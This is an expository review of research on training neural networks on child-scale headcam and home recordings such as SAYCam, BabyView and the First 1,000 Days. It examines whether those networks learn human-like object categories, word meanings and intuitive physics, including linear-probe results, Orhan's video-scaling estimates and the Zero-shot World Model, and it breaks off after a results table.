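# Do models trained on child-scale experience converge on human-like concepts?

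## The question, and a child's experience as training data

Computer scientists and developmental psychologists train neural networks on "child-scale data", which is similar in amount and kind to what one child, or a few dozen children, see and hear in the first years of life. Commercial AI is instead trained on huge collections of text and pictures. Child-scale data comes from small cameras that infants wear on their heads (headcam video), cameras and microphones that families keep in their living rooms, and transcripts of parents talking to children. Researchers want to find out which human concepts a general-purpose learner can acquire from that much experience, and whether its concepts then resemble a child's.

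The question matters because the strongest current models learn their concepts from material that people made. A large language model uses words like *chair* and *promise* much as people do, and a large vision model groups photographs much as people would. They learn from trillions of words or billions of images, and people wrote nearly all of the sentences, chose what to photograph, centered it in the frame and often added a caption. A network that has human-like concepts after such training may have found categories in the world that any learner could find, or it may have copied them from the people who produced its data, and it is hard to tell which. An infant's recordings are a sample of the evidence from which people actually learn these concepts, although they also reflect human choices, since the child points the camera and adults do the talking.

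The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, that the world has low-dimensional summaries (a few numbers in place of many details) that match human concepts and that many kinds of learner will find. If the hypothesis is right, a network trained on a child's data should arrive at much the same concepts as the child, without needing data from the internet.

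### Three meanings of convergence

"Converging on human-like concepts" can mean three different things, and a network can manage one of them without the others.

One way a network's concepts can be human-like is that it groups the same things together as people do, with cats in one group and cups in another. Another is that its similarities between things match ours. People think a cat is more like a dog than like a sofa. A network trained on video from a single household could separate cats, dogs and sofas perfectly and still place cats closest to sofas, because the family cat lies on the sofa all day.

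The last kind of agreement is extending a concept to new cases as people do. A three-year-old who knows *cup* from a few plastic beakers will normally apply it to a china teacup in a café. A network might have learned to rely on the bright plastic, or on the kitchen table under the beaker, and would then do badly on the teacup despite doing well on every cup in the house. This kind of agreement probably matters most to anyone who wants to rely on a machine's concept, because the cases that cause trouble are the ones missing from its training data.

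### Built-in concepts or general learning

Philosophers and psychologists argued about what children must be born with long before neural networks entered the discussion. *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) restates the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that any amount of evidence about how people use a word fits an infinite range of meanings. A child who hears "cat" as the cat walks past could take the word to mean this one animal, all animals, fur, or walking. Nativists conclude that children must be born with something that rules out most of these meanings. Elizabeth Spelke, for example, proposes in her theory of core knowledge that infants have an early, unlearned grasp of objects and agents. Researchers have proposed narrower constraints for word learning: a word names a whole object, different words have different meanings, and names for objects follow shape. Linguists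 make a parallel argument about grammar, called the "poverty of the stimulus", that the speech children hear contains too little evidence to determine the rules they end up with.

Empiricists answer that general learning mechanisms suffice, given enough experience. A child who hears "cat" on fifty occasions does not have to solve Quine's puzzle on the first, because the cat is the only thing present on most of them. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* that laboratory studies support each of these accounts but do not show how much each mechanism contributes outside the laboratory.

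Training a network on a child's recordings is a more direct test. If a network with few built-in assumptions learns a concept from the recordings, then that concept can be learned without specialised innate knowledge, even if children learn it another way. A failure is much weaker evidence for nativism, because the algorithm may be at fault or the camera may have missed too much of the child's experience. Every network also has an inductive bias, meaning that it prefers some generalisations over others before it has seen any data, and networks that process images already have a good deal of engineering built in. Researchers therefore disagree about how specific the starting assumptions have to be.

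### The recordings

SAYCam contains video from three children, two in the United States and one in Australia. According to Sullivan and colleagues, each child wore a camera on a headband for about two hours a week, starting at six to eight months old and stopping between the ages of two and two and a half. A fisheye lens widened the view to 109 by 70 degrees. The parents aimed to record one session a week at a fixed time and one at a random time. They recorded in their homes, cars, neighbourhoods and workplaces, and a session ended when the battery died or after 90 minutes. If a child refused the headband, the parents set the camera down nearby. All three mothers were psychologists, and none of the children had a sibling at the time. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) reports 221 hours of video from the child known as S, 141 from A and 137 from Y, at a resolution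 of 640 by 480 pixels.

To learn words, a network needs speech as well as video, and for some years only part of S's video had a usable transcript. Vong and colleagues used 61 hours from that part, recorded when S was between 6 and 25 months old, which contained 600,000 video frames and 37,500 utterances. Vong and Lake (2025) later ran speech-recognition software over all three children's recordings for *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* and obtained 266,000 utterances, about seven times as many.

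BabyView is a larger successor to SAYCam. *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) describes a GoPro camera on a child's safety helmet, turned upright to cover 100 degrees vertically and 75 horizontally. This lets an adult's face and the toy in the child's hands fit into the same picture, whereas SAYCam's camera often cut off the hands. Motion sensors record how the head moves. The first release had 868 hours from 31 families, and the 2026.1 release has 2,701 hours from 51 children. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the mainly English recordings from the 2026.1 release, which total 2,441 hours from 48 children. One child supplied 12 minutes and another 192 hours. Software produced the transcripts. In a sample from the homes of children under 18 months, Long and colleagues counted about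 26 errors per 100 words of adult speech. For the babies' own sounds, there were more errors than words, because the software tended to turn babble into sentences.

*The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) recorded 17 infants, most from close to birth, with fixed cameras and microphones in the main living areas of 15 American homes. The equipment ran 12 to 14 hours a day for a median of 944 days, producing by far the densest record of early childhood in this group. However, the cameras filmed from across the room rather than from the child's own viewpoint, so researchers have to infer what the infant was looking at.

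Other collections contain only words. CHILDES, the Child Language Data Exchange System, is a shared archive where research groups around the world deposit transcripts of children and the adults around them. Long and colleagues put its English part at about 29 million words, including speaker labels and other notes. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition in training language models on little text, supplies corpora of 10 million and 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger one contains 28.4 million words of CHILDES, 25.5 million of children's stories, 21.8 million of film subtitles, 15.3 million of simplified Wikipedia, and smaller amounts of adult conversation. Neither corpus is a record of what a child hears. The organisers cleaned the 2026 edition after an analysis found more hateful and sexualised text in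 the older version than in the corpora used to train some much larger models.

### How much of a childhood this is

A young child is awake for about 4,000 hours a year, the figure Frank and colleagues use and the target given on the BabyView project's *Dataset* page. That comes to 11 hours a day, or 333 a month. Dividing the length of the recordings by this rate gives the following.

| Recordings | Hours | Equivalent in one child's waking life |
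|---|---|---|
| SAYCam, 61 transcribed hours of child S | 61 | under 6 days |
| SAYCam, all three children | 499 | 1.5 months |
| BabyView 2026.1, mainly English part | 2,441 | 7.3 months |
| BabyView 2026.1, all 51 children | 2,701 | 8.1 months |
| First 1,000 Days, home with the fewest hours of infant presence | 1,795 | 5.4 months |
| First 1,000 Days, home with the most | 7,239 | 21.7 months |

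Raviv and colleagues report 1.18 million hours of raw recording, but several devices ran at once in each home and many of them filmed empty rooms. The last two rows of the table count only the hours in which software detected the infant, in the eight homes that the team has fully processed. About a quarter of the detections are wrong.

BabyView's eight months of video also slightly overstate how closely it matches one child's experience, because they are pooled from 51 children, with an average of less than five days from each. Raviv and colleagues found that each household has its own stable pattern of word use, which brief samples fail to capture. A network that learns from the pooled video therefore gets something like the experience of an average household, with more variety of rooms and faces than any one infant sees and less repetition.

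Vong and colleagues estimate that their 61 hours cover about 1% of S's waking time over the period, and the 4,000-hour figure leads to the same estimate. They also estimate that the 61 hours include 0.8% to 2.2% of his language input. But their starting numbers (225,000 words, against 2 to 7 million heard per year) work out to 2% to 7% over 19 months, which is still a small fraction.

Estimates of how much speech children hear differ widely. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives a range of 100,000 to a million words a month, with a rough ceiling of 30 to 40 million by age three. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) collects three estimates for age five, which together span 6 million to 60 million words. At Frank's monthly rates, the 10-million-word BabyLM corpus may represent less than a year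 of speech in a talkative household or more than eight years in a quiet one. Frank treats 24 million words of CHILDES as roughly everything a three-year-old has heard. BabyView's transcripts are far smaller, and *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) pools 4.67 million words from them. BabyLM's 100-million-word corpus corresponds to about age 13, by the estimate in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), long after most people have acquired the concepts at issue.

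The gap is much larger for commercial models, though its size depends on what one counts. CLIP, an image-and-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures, over 10,000 times the number of utterances in the transcribed part of SAYCam. At the rate in BabyView, about 697 utterances an hour, a child would need about 143 years to hear as many utterances as CLIP had captions. Utterances are also less useful as training data, because a caption usually describes its picture, while everyday talk usually doesn't describe what the child is seeing.

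For language, the gap is enormous by any estimate. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At the usual rate of roughly 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 25 trillion words, more than 600,000 times Frank's upper estimate for a three-year-old.

The comparison is less clear for vision. Meta's vision model DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images. A child who took in one frame per second would see 14.4 million a year and would need 118 years to catch up. But researchers use one frame per second by convention, to save computation. At the 30 frames per second of an ordinary headcam, the child passes 1.7 billion before the age of four. Nearly all of those frames are close copies of the ones before and after, and they show the same few rooms, while DINOv3's images are a more varied, curated selection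 from the internet. What researchers call the "data gap" is thus mainly a difference in quantity for words but at least partly a difference in kind for images, and more hours in the same rooms would not necessarily close it.

### What the recordings leave out

A camera records light and sound, but a child also feels the weight of a cup, drops it on purpose, and gets it back. Vong and colleagues list action and embodiment among the things SAYCam lacks, but add that their network still benefits from the child's actions, because the child had already turned towards whatever was interesting. BabyView's motion sensors record how the child's head moves, but not the hands.

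Headcams do not record where the eyes point. *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning* explains that eye-tracking equipment would be unsafe for infants at home with no experimenter present. The centre of the headcam image is still a rough guide to gaze. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) cites eye-tracking studies in which 80% of children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of it. But 20 degrees in every direction covers a good part of a cluttered table, and the video does not show which object on it held the child's attention.

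The recordings also leave out much of a child's experience. Both headcam datasets start at about five or six months of age or later, when infants have already seen a good deal. Parents decide when to record, and BabyView families have six months to withdraw footage they don't want to share. Bathtime is missing, and because most BabyView footage is filmed at home for privacy, shops, buses and playgrounds rarely appear. SAYCam has somewhat more footage from outside the home. The families are also unusual, since 24 of the 31 in BabyView's first release had a parent with a graduate degree. Networks that learn words usually receive a transcript, which omits tone of voice and already marks where one word ends and the next begins.

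### How the networks learn, and how researchers test them

An encoder is a network that turns an image, a sound or a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar inputs should get similar embeddings. Researchers often measure the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on raw data without human labels. The network may have to predict a hidden part of a video from the rest, or to produce matching embeddings for two different crops of one frame. Contrastive learning is the variety that most of the word-learning experiments use. It pulls the embeddings of things that occur together closer and pushes other pairs apart. Vong and Lake take a batch of *N* video frames, each with the utterance that accompanied it, and train the network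 to make this quantity small:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}$$

*v* is the embedding of a frame, *u* is the embedding of an utterance, and *τ* controls how heavily the formula weights the best match. The fraction compares a frame's match with its own utterance to its matches with all the utterances in the batch, so it approaches 1 when the right pair stands out. A second term does the same starting from the utterances, and training minimises the average of the two. The formula contains no list of objects or categories, so any concepts that emerge must come from the pairing of frames with utterances or from the encoder that the researchers started with.

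Some experiments train the image encoder on children's video alone. Others use an off-the-shelf encoder already trained on internet-scale data and train only the link between pictures and words, so only the word learning is child-scale.

To find out what an encoder has learned, researchers often use a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, collect its embeddings for a set of labelled images, and train a simple classifier to predict each label from a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. High accuracy means that the information is there and easy to extract, but not that the encoder had sorted the images that way by itself, because the classifier learns the category boundaries from the labels. Vong and colleagues trained their fullest probe on thousands of labelled frames, help that no infant gets. A probe is therefore fairly weak evidence of convergence, even in the first sense, sorting.

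In a forced-choice test, the model receives a word and, usually, four images, and picks the image whose embedding is closest to that of the word, so guessing scores 25%. Psychologists test infants in a similar way, by saying a word and watching which picture the child looks at. When the images are frames from the same child's video, the test measures sorting. When they are photographs of unfamiliar objects on a plain background, it also measures extension, though the plain background makes this fairly easy. The difficulty also depends on the three wrong answers, which researchers commonly draw at random from the other categories. It is much easier to tell a cat from a car, a crib and some stairs than from a dog.

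Researchers usually measure the second sense, agreement about which things are more alike, with representational similarity. They compute how similar the model's embeddings are for many pairs of things, ask people to rate the same pairs for similarity, and correlate the two sets of numbers.

Comparison with real children mostly relies on the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory (CDI), a checklist on which parents mark the words their child understands or says. SAYCam, BabyView and the First 1,000 Days all collected CDI data, monthly or every three months. Frank considers the CDI well validated, but notes that it also reflects how readily a child talks. He considers reports of what children say generally more reliable than reports of what they understand. The CDI also doesn't show what a child means by a word, so a toddler who calls every four-legged animal "dog" gets the same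 tick as one who uses the word as adults do.

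## Learning object categories from headcam video without words

Infants begin to sort what they see into categories long before they talk. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* cites experiments in which babies of three or four months, after looking at pictures of dogs, preferred to look at a bird. These babies had not been told what a dog is, so a network meant to explain their categories must also learn without labels. Researchers therefore train vision networks on headcam frames alone, without sound or transcripts, and then look for categories in the embeddings.

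### How a network learns from unlabelled frames

Training needs a task with right answers, and without labels those answers have to come from the video itself. A widely used method called DINO gets them by altering images. A program makes two copies of a frame and crops, flips, blurs or recolours each one differently. One copy goes to a "student" network and the other to a "teacher" network of the same design. Each network turns its copy into probabilities over a large number of unnamed slots, and training adjusts the student to reduce

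$$H=-\sum_i t_i\log s_i$$

where *t* and *s* are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to slot *i*. For any given output of the teacher, *H* is smallest when the student's probabilities match it. The teacher's internal weights are a running average of the student's, so the target changes slowly. The two networks could match perfectly by putting every image in the same slot, and DINO includes corrections that prevent this.

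What the student learns depends on the alterations. If one copy is reddish and the other grey, the student must ignore colour to match the teacher. If the crops show different parts of a dog, it has to find something the parts have in common. The engineers who choose the alterations therefore partly decide what the model treats as the same thing. Their choice is an inductive bias, although a much more general one than an innate grasp of objects.

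Masked prediction depends less on such choices. A masked autoencoder cuts the frame into small square patches, hides most of them, and learns to fill them in. A standard frame of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and hiding three quarters of them leaves 49 visible. To fill in a dog's legs from its head and tail, the network must have learned something about how a dog's body is arranged.

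A network can also learn from when video frames were recorded. A child's view changes every second, but over five minutes she mostly stays in the same place with the same things. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Emin Orhan, Vaibhav Gupta and Brenden Lake cut each SAYCam child's video into 288-second episodes and trained a network to identify which episode a frame came from. Child S's 221 hours make nearly 2,800 episodes. Head angle is little help with this task, so the network does better to use things that last, such as the cat on the sofa, though background such as wallpaper works equally well. The researchers also tried contrastive learning, treating neighbouring frames as matching pairs and frames from other times as mismatches.

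### What the networks learned

Orhan, Gupta and Lake trained small networks, each on one child's video, and tested them with linear probes. On 58,000 labelled frames from child S, in 26 categories such as cat, chair and window, learning to identify episodes worked better than either contrastive method. In some tests it also worked better than training on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million internet photographs labelled by people in 1,000 categories. Networks trained on the other two children's video also did well on S's frames, so they had learned more than what one home looks like.

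They also tested extension to new objects, using videos of toys. The probe learned from 27 toys in each of 12 categories and then categorised three others from each, and its accuracy remained reasonably high. ImageNet photographs were much harder. A probe on the network trained on child S's video categorised 20.9% correctly, compared with about 25% for a network trained on video from all three children and 1.2% for an untrained network.

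Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, used larger networks called vision transformers, which start with no information about which patches of an image are neighbours. DINO gave better results than masked prediction. Their nine tests included recognising objects and places and marking the pixels that belong to an object. They expressed each result as a percentage of the same network's score after DINO training on all of ImageNet.

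| Training data | Average score (all of ImageNet = 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6 |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5 |
| Adults' headcams, 200 hours | 65.6 |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5 |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5 |

Child S's video contains about 3.5 million frames at five frames per second, and training on them worked about as well as training on 128,000 photographs. One of the nine tests uses S's own frames, which gives the headcam networks an advantage on that test. Networks trained on the three children's videos had similar results, so the outcome doesn't seem to depend much on which child's video is used.

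Orhan and Lake also found broad categories without training a classifier. They averaged the embeddings of the test photographs in each ImageNet category and plotted the 1,000 averages. In the network trained on child S, dogs lay near other dogs, and birds, vehicles, clothing and musical instruments each formed a group. This is better evidence than a probe score, but it still depends on labels, because the researchers used them to decide which photographs to average. The average for one breed of dog can be close to the averages for other breeds even if the individual photographs are widely scattered.

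Researchers have since gained more video and better training methods. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained DINOv2, a successor to DINO that adds masked prediction, on 863 hours of BabyView. The resulting encoder scored about 51 on a set of object-recognition tests, where chance is about 2 and the off-the-shelf DINOv2 encoder scores 76. That is 67% of the off-the-shelf score, similar to the SAYCam figures, although the tests and the reference model are different. On estimating depth and counting objects, the BabyView encoder scored about 38 and the off-the-shelf encoder 44, so most of the shortfall is in recognising objects.

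### Why internet photographs teach more

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that headcam video is hard to learn from because the camera moves and blurs, objects hide one another, and children see few different places. The training methods may also be poorly suited to such video, since engineers developed most of them on tidy photographs with one object in the center.

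To help separate these causes, Lin and colleagues trained the same kind of network on four collections of roughly equal size. The network scored 51 when trained on BabyView, 53 on adults' headcam video, 55 on instructional videos from the internet, and 66 on curated photographs. The child's point of view therefore lowered the score only slightly compared with an adult's. People who film instructional videos want the object to be visible, so if shaking and hidden objects were the main problem, those videos should have closed more of the gap with photographs. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of blur, however.

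A lack of variety is a more likely cause. When Orhan and Lake used only a tenth of ImageNet, the remaining photographs were just as sharp and well framed, but the score fell by 30 points and the network attended more to backgrounds. Orhan, Gupta and Lake measured variety more directly by putting equal numbers of images from several collections through a strong off-the-shelf network and examining how many independent dimensions the embeddings filled. Child S's video was less varied than ImageNet, because neighbouring frames look alike, but slightly more varied than ordinary third-person video.

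The number of different scenes can't be the whole explanation either. The 200 hours of YouTube video came from 89,600 clips, while child S's video shows the surroundings of one family, but the scores were only about five points apart. Many views of the same few things seem to make up for some of the missing variety.

*A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* analysed head-camera recordings of 87 mealtimes from 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. For an average category, such as cup or spoon, one object accounted for 48% of what the infant saw of that category, and three objects accounted for 78%. Even so, laboratory studies show that infants of this age look towards an unfamiliar cup when they hear "cup". The infant's own cup appears upright, upside down, half hidden and on the floor, so the images form clusters of similar views with looser links between them. The researchers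 built small artificial training sets with the same mix of similar and varied views, and networks trained on them generalised to new objects after little training.

*Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views* (Tsutsui, Crandall and Yu, 2021) compared children's and parents' views of the same toys. The toys looked larger and more varied in the children's views, and classifiers trained on image collections of this kind generalised better. A small set of familiar objects may therefore be good material for learning a category like *cup*, but it prepares a model poorly for ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories include over a hundred dog breeds. Part of the measured shortfall of headcam-trained models on ImageNet comes from categories that toddlers don't know.

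The training method could also explain why networks trained on headcam video mix objects up with their surroundings. DINO trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. In a photograph of a dog, two crops usually show parts of the same dog, but in a frame from a cluttered kitchen, one crop may show a cup and the other a chair leg. None of the comparisons above isolates this effect.

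In *How Well Do Unsupervised Learning Algorithms Model Human Real-time and Life-long Learning?* (2022), Zhuang, Xiang and colleagues compared learning methods under more lifelike conditions. They sorted 200 hours of child S's video by his age, divided it into 100 segments, and trained networks on the segments in order, mixing in earlier material as a form of memory. Most other experiments shuffle the frames, which makes learning easier. Two older contrastive methods, SimCLR and MoCo v2, did better than newer methods, including masked prediction, that had beaten them on standard benchmarks. The older methods push the embeddings of different images apart, and Zhuang and colleagues argue that this helps when most incoming images look alike. Adding the same step to DINO improved its results.

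*Towards Stable Self-Supervised Object Representations in Unconstrained Egocentric Video* (Tan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method designed for cluttered first-person video. The method uses the teacher network's attention to mark regions that might be objects, then trains the student network to match the teacher's output for the whole frame by combining its outputs for those regions. It also compares each region across nearby frames, discarding pairs whose teacher embeddings differ too much, as happens when something blocks the view. Estimated distances help it separate objects from the background. The method located objects 8% better than earlier self-supervised methods. But the training video was a 65-minute walk through Zurich, and the distances came from an off-the-shelf network, so the result shows that better methods can learn more from such video but not yet that a child's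 recordings are enough.

### How much video would be enough

Orhan has twice estimated how much video a network would need to recognise objects as well as people do, and the two estimates differ greatly. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, trained networks on up to 1,301 hours of headcam video and films. He then gave them 13 labelled photographs from each ImageNet category, as many as people had received in an earlier experiment. The right category was among the people's five best guesses about 90% of the time, and among the networks' about 43% of the time. Orhan fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of hours and estimated from it that the networks would need about a million years of video if they learned by identifying episodes, and over a billion years if they learned with DINO.

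Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, repeated the exercise with 4,971 hours of video, and this time he also varied the size of the network and the resolution of the images. He fitted the results of 78 networks to the formula

$$\text{accuracy}=(a_1\log n+b_1)(a_2\log d+b_2)(a_3\log r+b_3)$$

where *n* is the amount of video, *d* the number of adjustable weights in the network and *r* the number of pixels. He concluded that 20,000 hours, 2.5 billion weights and frames of 952 by 952 pixels should be enough to reach human accuracy. At a child's 4,000 waking hours a year, that is five years of video. The two estimates are compatible, because for the smallest network at the lowest resolution the newer experiment also gives between 1 million and 100 million years.

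The optimistic estimate depends on several assumptions, including how many labelled photographs the network gets per category. With 13, as in the human experiment, the formula predicts only 83.5%. With about 26, it predicts 93.6%, which is above the human level. Orhan allows the network more because the people had already met many of the categories in daily life. This is fair, but nobody knows how many extra labels would make up for that experience, and the number chosen can greatly change the estimate. In the 2021 experiment, the same doubling cut the estimate for the episode method from 900,000 years to 6,400.

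The formula also has no upper limit. If the video, network and resolution all doubled once more, it would predict an accuracy above 100%, so it must fail near the range in which Orhan uses it. The effect of resolution is uncertain too, because he trained only the largest network on the sharper images, and SAYCam's frames are just 480 pixels high.

The source of the video matters too. Only about 10% came from SAYCam's child headcams, while 74% came from headcams worn by 923 mostly adult participants and 13% came from films. Orhan points out that equal lengths of SAYCam and adult headcam video give similar results, and the scores in the table above support this. But those comparisons used about 200 hours of video. The similarity may not hold at 20,000 hours, because video from one child would show the same rooms far more often than video from hundreds of people.

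Recognising distorted pictures, such as silhouettes and noisy images, would take even more. People get 72.3% of these right, and the formula predicts 70.6% after 125,000 hours (31 years of waking life), assuming far larger networks and many additional labels. Orhan's experiment shows that the million-year estimate was largely due to small networks and coarse images. It is weaker evidence that one childhood would be enough, and BabyView's 2,701 hours are too few to test that.

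### Shape, texture and background

As children learn words, they come to extend object names by shape, so they call a new cup a cup whether it is made of tin or glass. Researchers can test a network for the same preference with pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Orhan's tests include some pictures of this kind, but he reports only an average over 17 sets of distorted pictures, most of which test other things, such as noise and contrast. His best network averaged 28% after a few hundred practice images. It is clearly much less robust than a person, but the average can't show whether it follows shape or texture.

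The more indirect evidence suggests that texture and background strongly influence these networks. Orhan and Lake looked up the photographs closest to a given one in the embeddings of the network trained on child S's video. For a thatched roof, the network returned rolls of hay, which have a similar surface. Other mistakes preserved an object's overall shape, so shape has some influence too. Orhan and Lake also trained a different kind of network to complete the lower half of a picture. It usually continued the colour, texture and rough outline, but it drew a dog's legs poorly.

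Orhan, Gupta and Lake mapped which parts of a frame led their network to classify it as "cat", and the region was usually larger than the cat. Networks trained on headcam video were also worse than ImageNet-trained ones at recognising objects against backgrounds absent from the probe's training data, so their categories may generalise poorly to new places. A direct comparison with children would require cue-conflict results that are reported separately and come from tests using objects toddlers know.

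### Reading out a category is easier than forming one

Most of the scores above come from linear probes, which can read out a category that the network has not formed by itself. Suppose two of the 1,000 numbers in an embedding differ between cats and dogs, and the rest reflect the room and the lighting. The probe can put all its weight on those two numbers and separate the animals perfectly. But when all 1,000 numbers are compared equally, the embedding of a cat in the kitchen would still be closer to that of a dog in the kitchen than to that of a cat in another room.

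Orhan's 2021 estimates show how much the labels can contribute. He estimated that the same networks, trained to identify episodes, would need 900,000 years of visual experience to reach human accuracy with 13 labelled photographs per category, but about four years with a linear probe trained on all of ImageNet's labels. He concluded that a linear classifier with enough labels can do fairly well even on weak features. Similarly, Frank and colleagues found that embeddings from encoders trained on BabyView could be used to categorise a set of test photographs almost perfectly, but supported word learning far less well than those from off-the-shelf encoders. Aw and colleagues object to probes because each new task needs its own labelled examples, and their Zero-shot World Model is an attempt to do without probes.

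Tests that measure distances between embeddings are closer to the infant experiments. In an ABX test, researchers take two photographs from one category and one from another, and check whether the two from the same category have the more similar embeddings, without training a classifier on labels. Lin and colleagues average such a test with linear probes in their object-recognition score, so the BabyView encoder's score of 51 doesn't show how well it groups objects without a trained classifier.

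The nearest neighbours that Orhan and Lake examined are more informative on this point. In the network trained on child S, the photographs closest to a given one often showed something related. When the network failed to match an elephant with other elephants, it often returned dogs, monkeys or other mammals. An untrained network mostly matched photographs by colour. Training on one child's video therefore seems to produce rough groupings such as *animal* without labels. The evidence for narrower categories such as *cat* or *cup*, which toddlers learn to name first, still comes mainly from probes.

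## Learning about solid objects, depth and simple physics

A network can group pictures of cups together without representing a cup as a separate solid thing that someone could pick up. Infants seem to understand objects as separate solid things before they can name any. Spelke (1994) described their understanding with three principles: objects move as connected wholes (cohesion), travel along connected, unobstructed paths (continuity), and change each other's motion only when they touch (contact). Infants also learn early about particular kinds of contact, such as pushing, support and containment. *Cross-linguistic regularities and learner biases reflect "core" mechanics* illustrates containment with a ball and a cup. When someone moves the cup, a ball inside it moves too, but a ball behind it usually stays put.

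### Why Spelke thinks this knowledge is built in

Most of the evidence comes from measuring how long infants look at things, because they look longer at what is new or unexpected. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) describes experiments in which four-month-olds watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind another object. Once the infants lost interest, the experimenters showed them either one whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. The infants looked equally long at both if the original rod had been still, but longer at the two pieces if its visible ends had moved together, so they had apparently perceived the moving rod as a single connected object. This also happened when the infant's chair moved along with the rod, keeping the rod's image in the same place in the infant's view, so the infants were responding to movement through space, not just to movement across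 the eye.

Infants can learn a lot in four months, and *Origins of Knowledge* points out that such results fit early learning as well as unlearned ability. Nativists therefore rely more on evidence from newborns and newly hatched chicks, which Spelke reports can also perceive partly hidden objects as complete. She suggests that spontaneous brain activity before birth may simulate moving objects and so prepare the animal to see them. Researchers have found brain activity in fetal mice that resembles the flow of a scene past a moving animal.

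This early knowledge has odd gaps, however. When a toy duck and a shoe appeared in turn from behind the same screen, ten-month-olds were not surprised if the screen came down to show only one. They had noticed that the two looked different but did not use this to count objects. Spelke compares the underlying system to the physics engine of a video game, which keeps a list of bodies with positions and masses and calculates where each will be a moment later. A learning-based account has to explain how a network could acquire similar knowledge without starting from such a list.

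### How the Zero-shot World Model works

Aw and colleagues designed the Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) to learn about objects from children's video. "Zero-shot" means that it performs a task without having trained on examples of that task. The model takes two frames recorded between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart and divides each into 1,024 small patches. It receives the whole first frame and a random 10% of the patches from the second, about 102, and predicts the rest of the second frame:

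$$\hat f_2=\Psi_\theta\big(f_1,\,m(f_2)\big),\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\big\langle\lVert f_2-\hat f_2\rVert^2\big\rangle$$

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the frames, *m*(*f*₂) is the visible tenth of the second frame, and Ψ is the network with weights *θ*. Training adjusts *θ* to minimize the average squared pixel error over all pairs of frames.

This uneven division of information separates appearance from motion. The network can take colours and textures from the first frame, and the few visible patches of the second frame show where things have moved. In a test on 100 internet clips, revealing 1% of the patches reduced the prediction error by 65%, and revealing 10% reduced it by 90%. Moving a single patch can therefore change the network's prediction of how the scene moves without changing the scene's appearance.

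Suppose the researchers want to find the outline of a mug in a photograph. They give the network the photograph as the first frame. For the second frame, they reveal one patch from the mug's handle, shifted about 30 pixels to the right, and the corners of the picture in their original places to show that the camera has not moved. In the training video, a handle moves with its mug, so the network predicts a picture in which the whole mug has shifted and the table has not. The researchers then measure how far each point moved between the photograph and the prediction, and mark the points that moved far enough as the mug. They repeat this in eight directions and combine the results. The method needs no labelled outlines, but it does define an object as whatever moves together when one part moves.

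The researchers estimate other quantities in the same way, by changing an input and comparing two predictions. To track a point from one frame to the next (estimating optical flow), they add a small white dot at that point in the first frame. They run the network with and without the dot, and the point has moved to where the two predictions differ most. They estimate depth by applying this method to simultaneous pictures from a left and a right camera, since near points shift more between the two views than distant ones. For physical interactions, they show the network where a hand ends up and have it predict what happens to the objects.

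### What it learned from children's video

Aw and colleagues trained the model, which they called BabyZWM, on 868 hours of BabyView video from 34 children. That is about three months of waking life, assuming 10 waking hours a day as they do. For comparison, they trained DINOv3 and V-JEPA2 on the same video. V-JEPA2, a model from Meta, predicts the embeddings of hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels. Neither comparison network has a built-in way to do these tasks, so for motion, depth and outlines the researchers matched patches with similar embeddings, using the settings that gave each network its best score.

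| Model | Points followed correctly | Depth judgements correct | Overlap with true outlines (0 to 1) | Physical outcomes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyZWM, 170 million weights | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.496 | 94–98% |
| BabyZWM, 1 billion weights | 65.0% | 89.3% | 0.500 | 95–99% |
| DINOv3 trained on BabyView | 34.9% | 72.8% | 0.484 | not applicable |
| V-JEPA2 trained on BabyView | 21.5% | 68.0% | 0.373 | 37% |
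| ZWM, 1 billion weights, 7,000 hours of varied video | 74.0% | 96.1% | 0.610 | 100% |
| Best specialised model trained with labels | 62.5% | 100% | 0.622 | none available |

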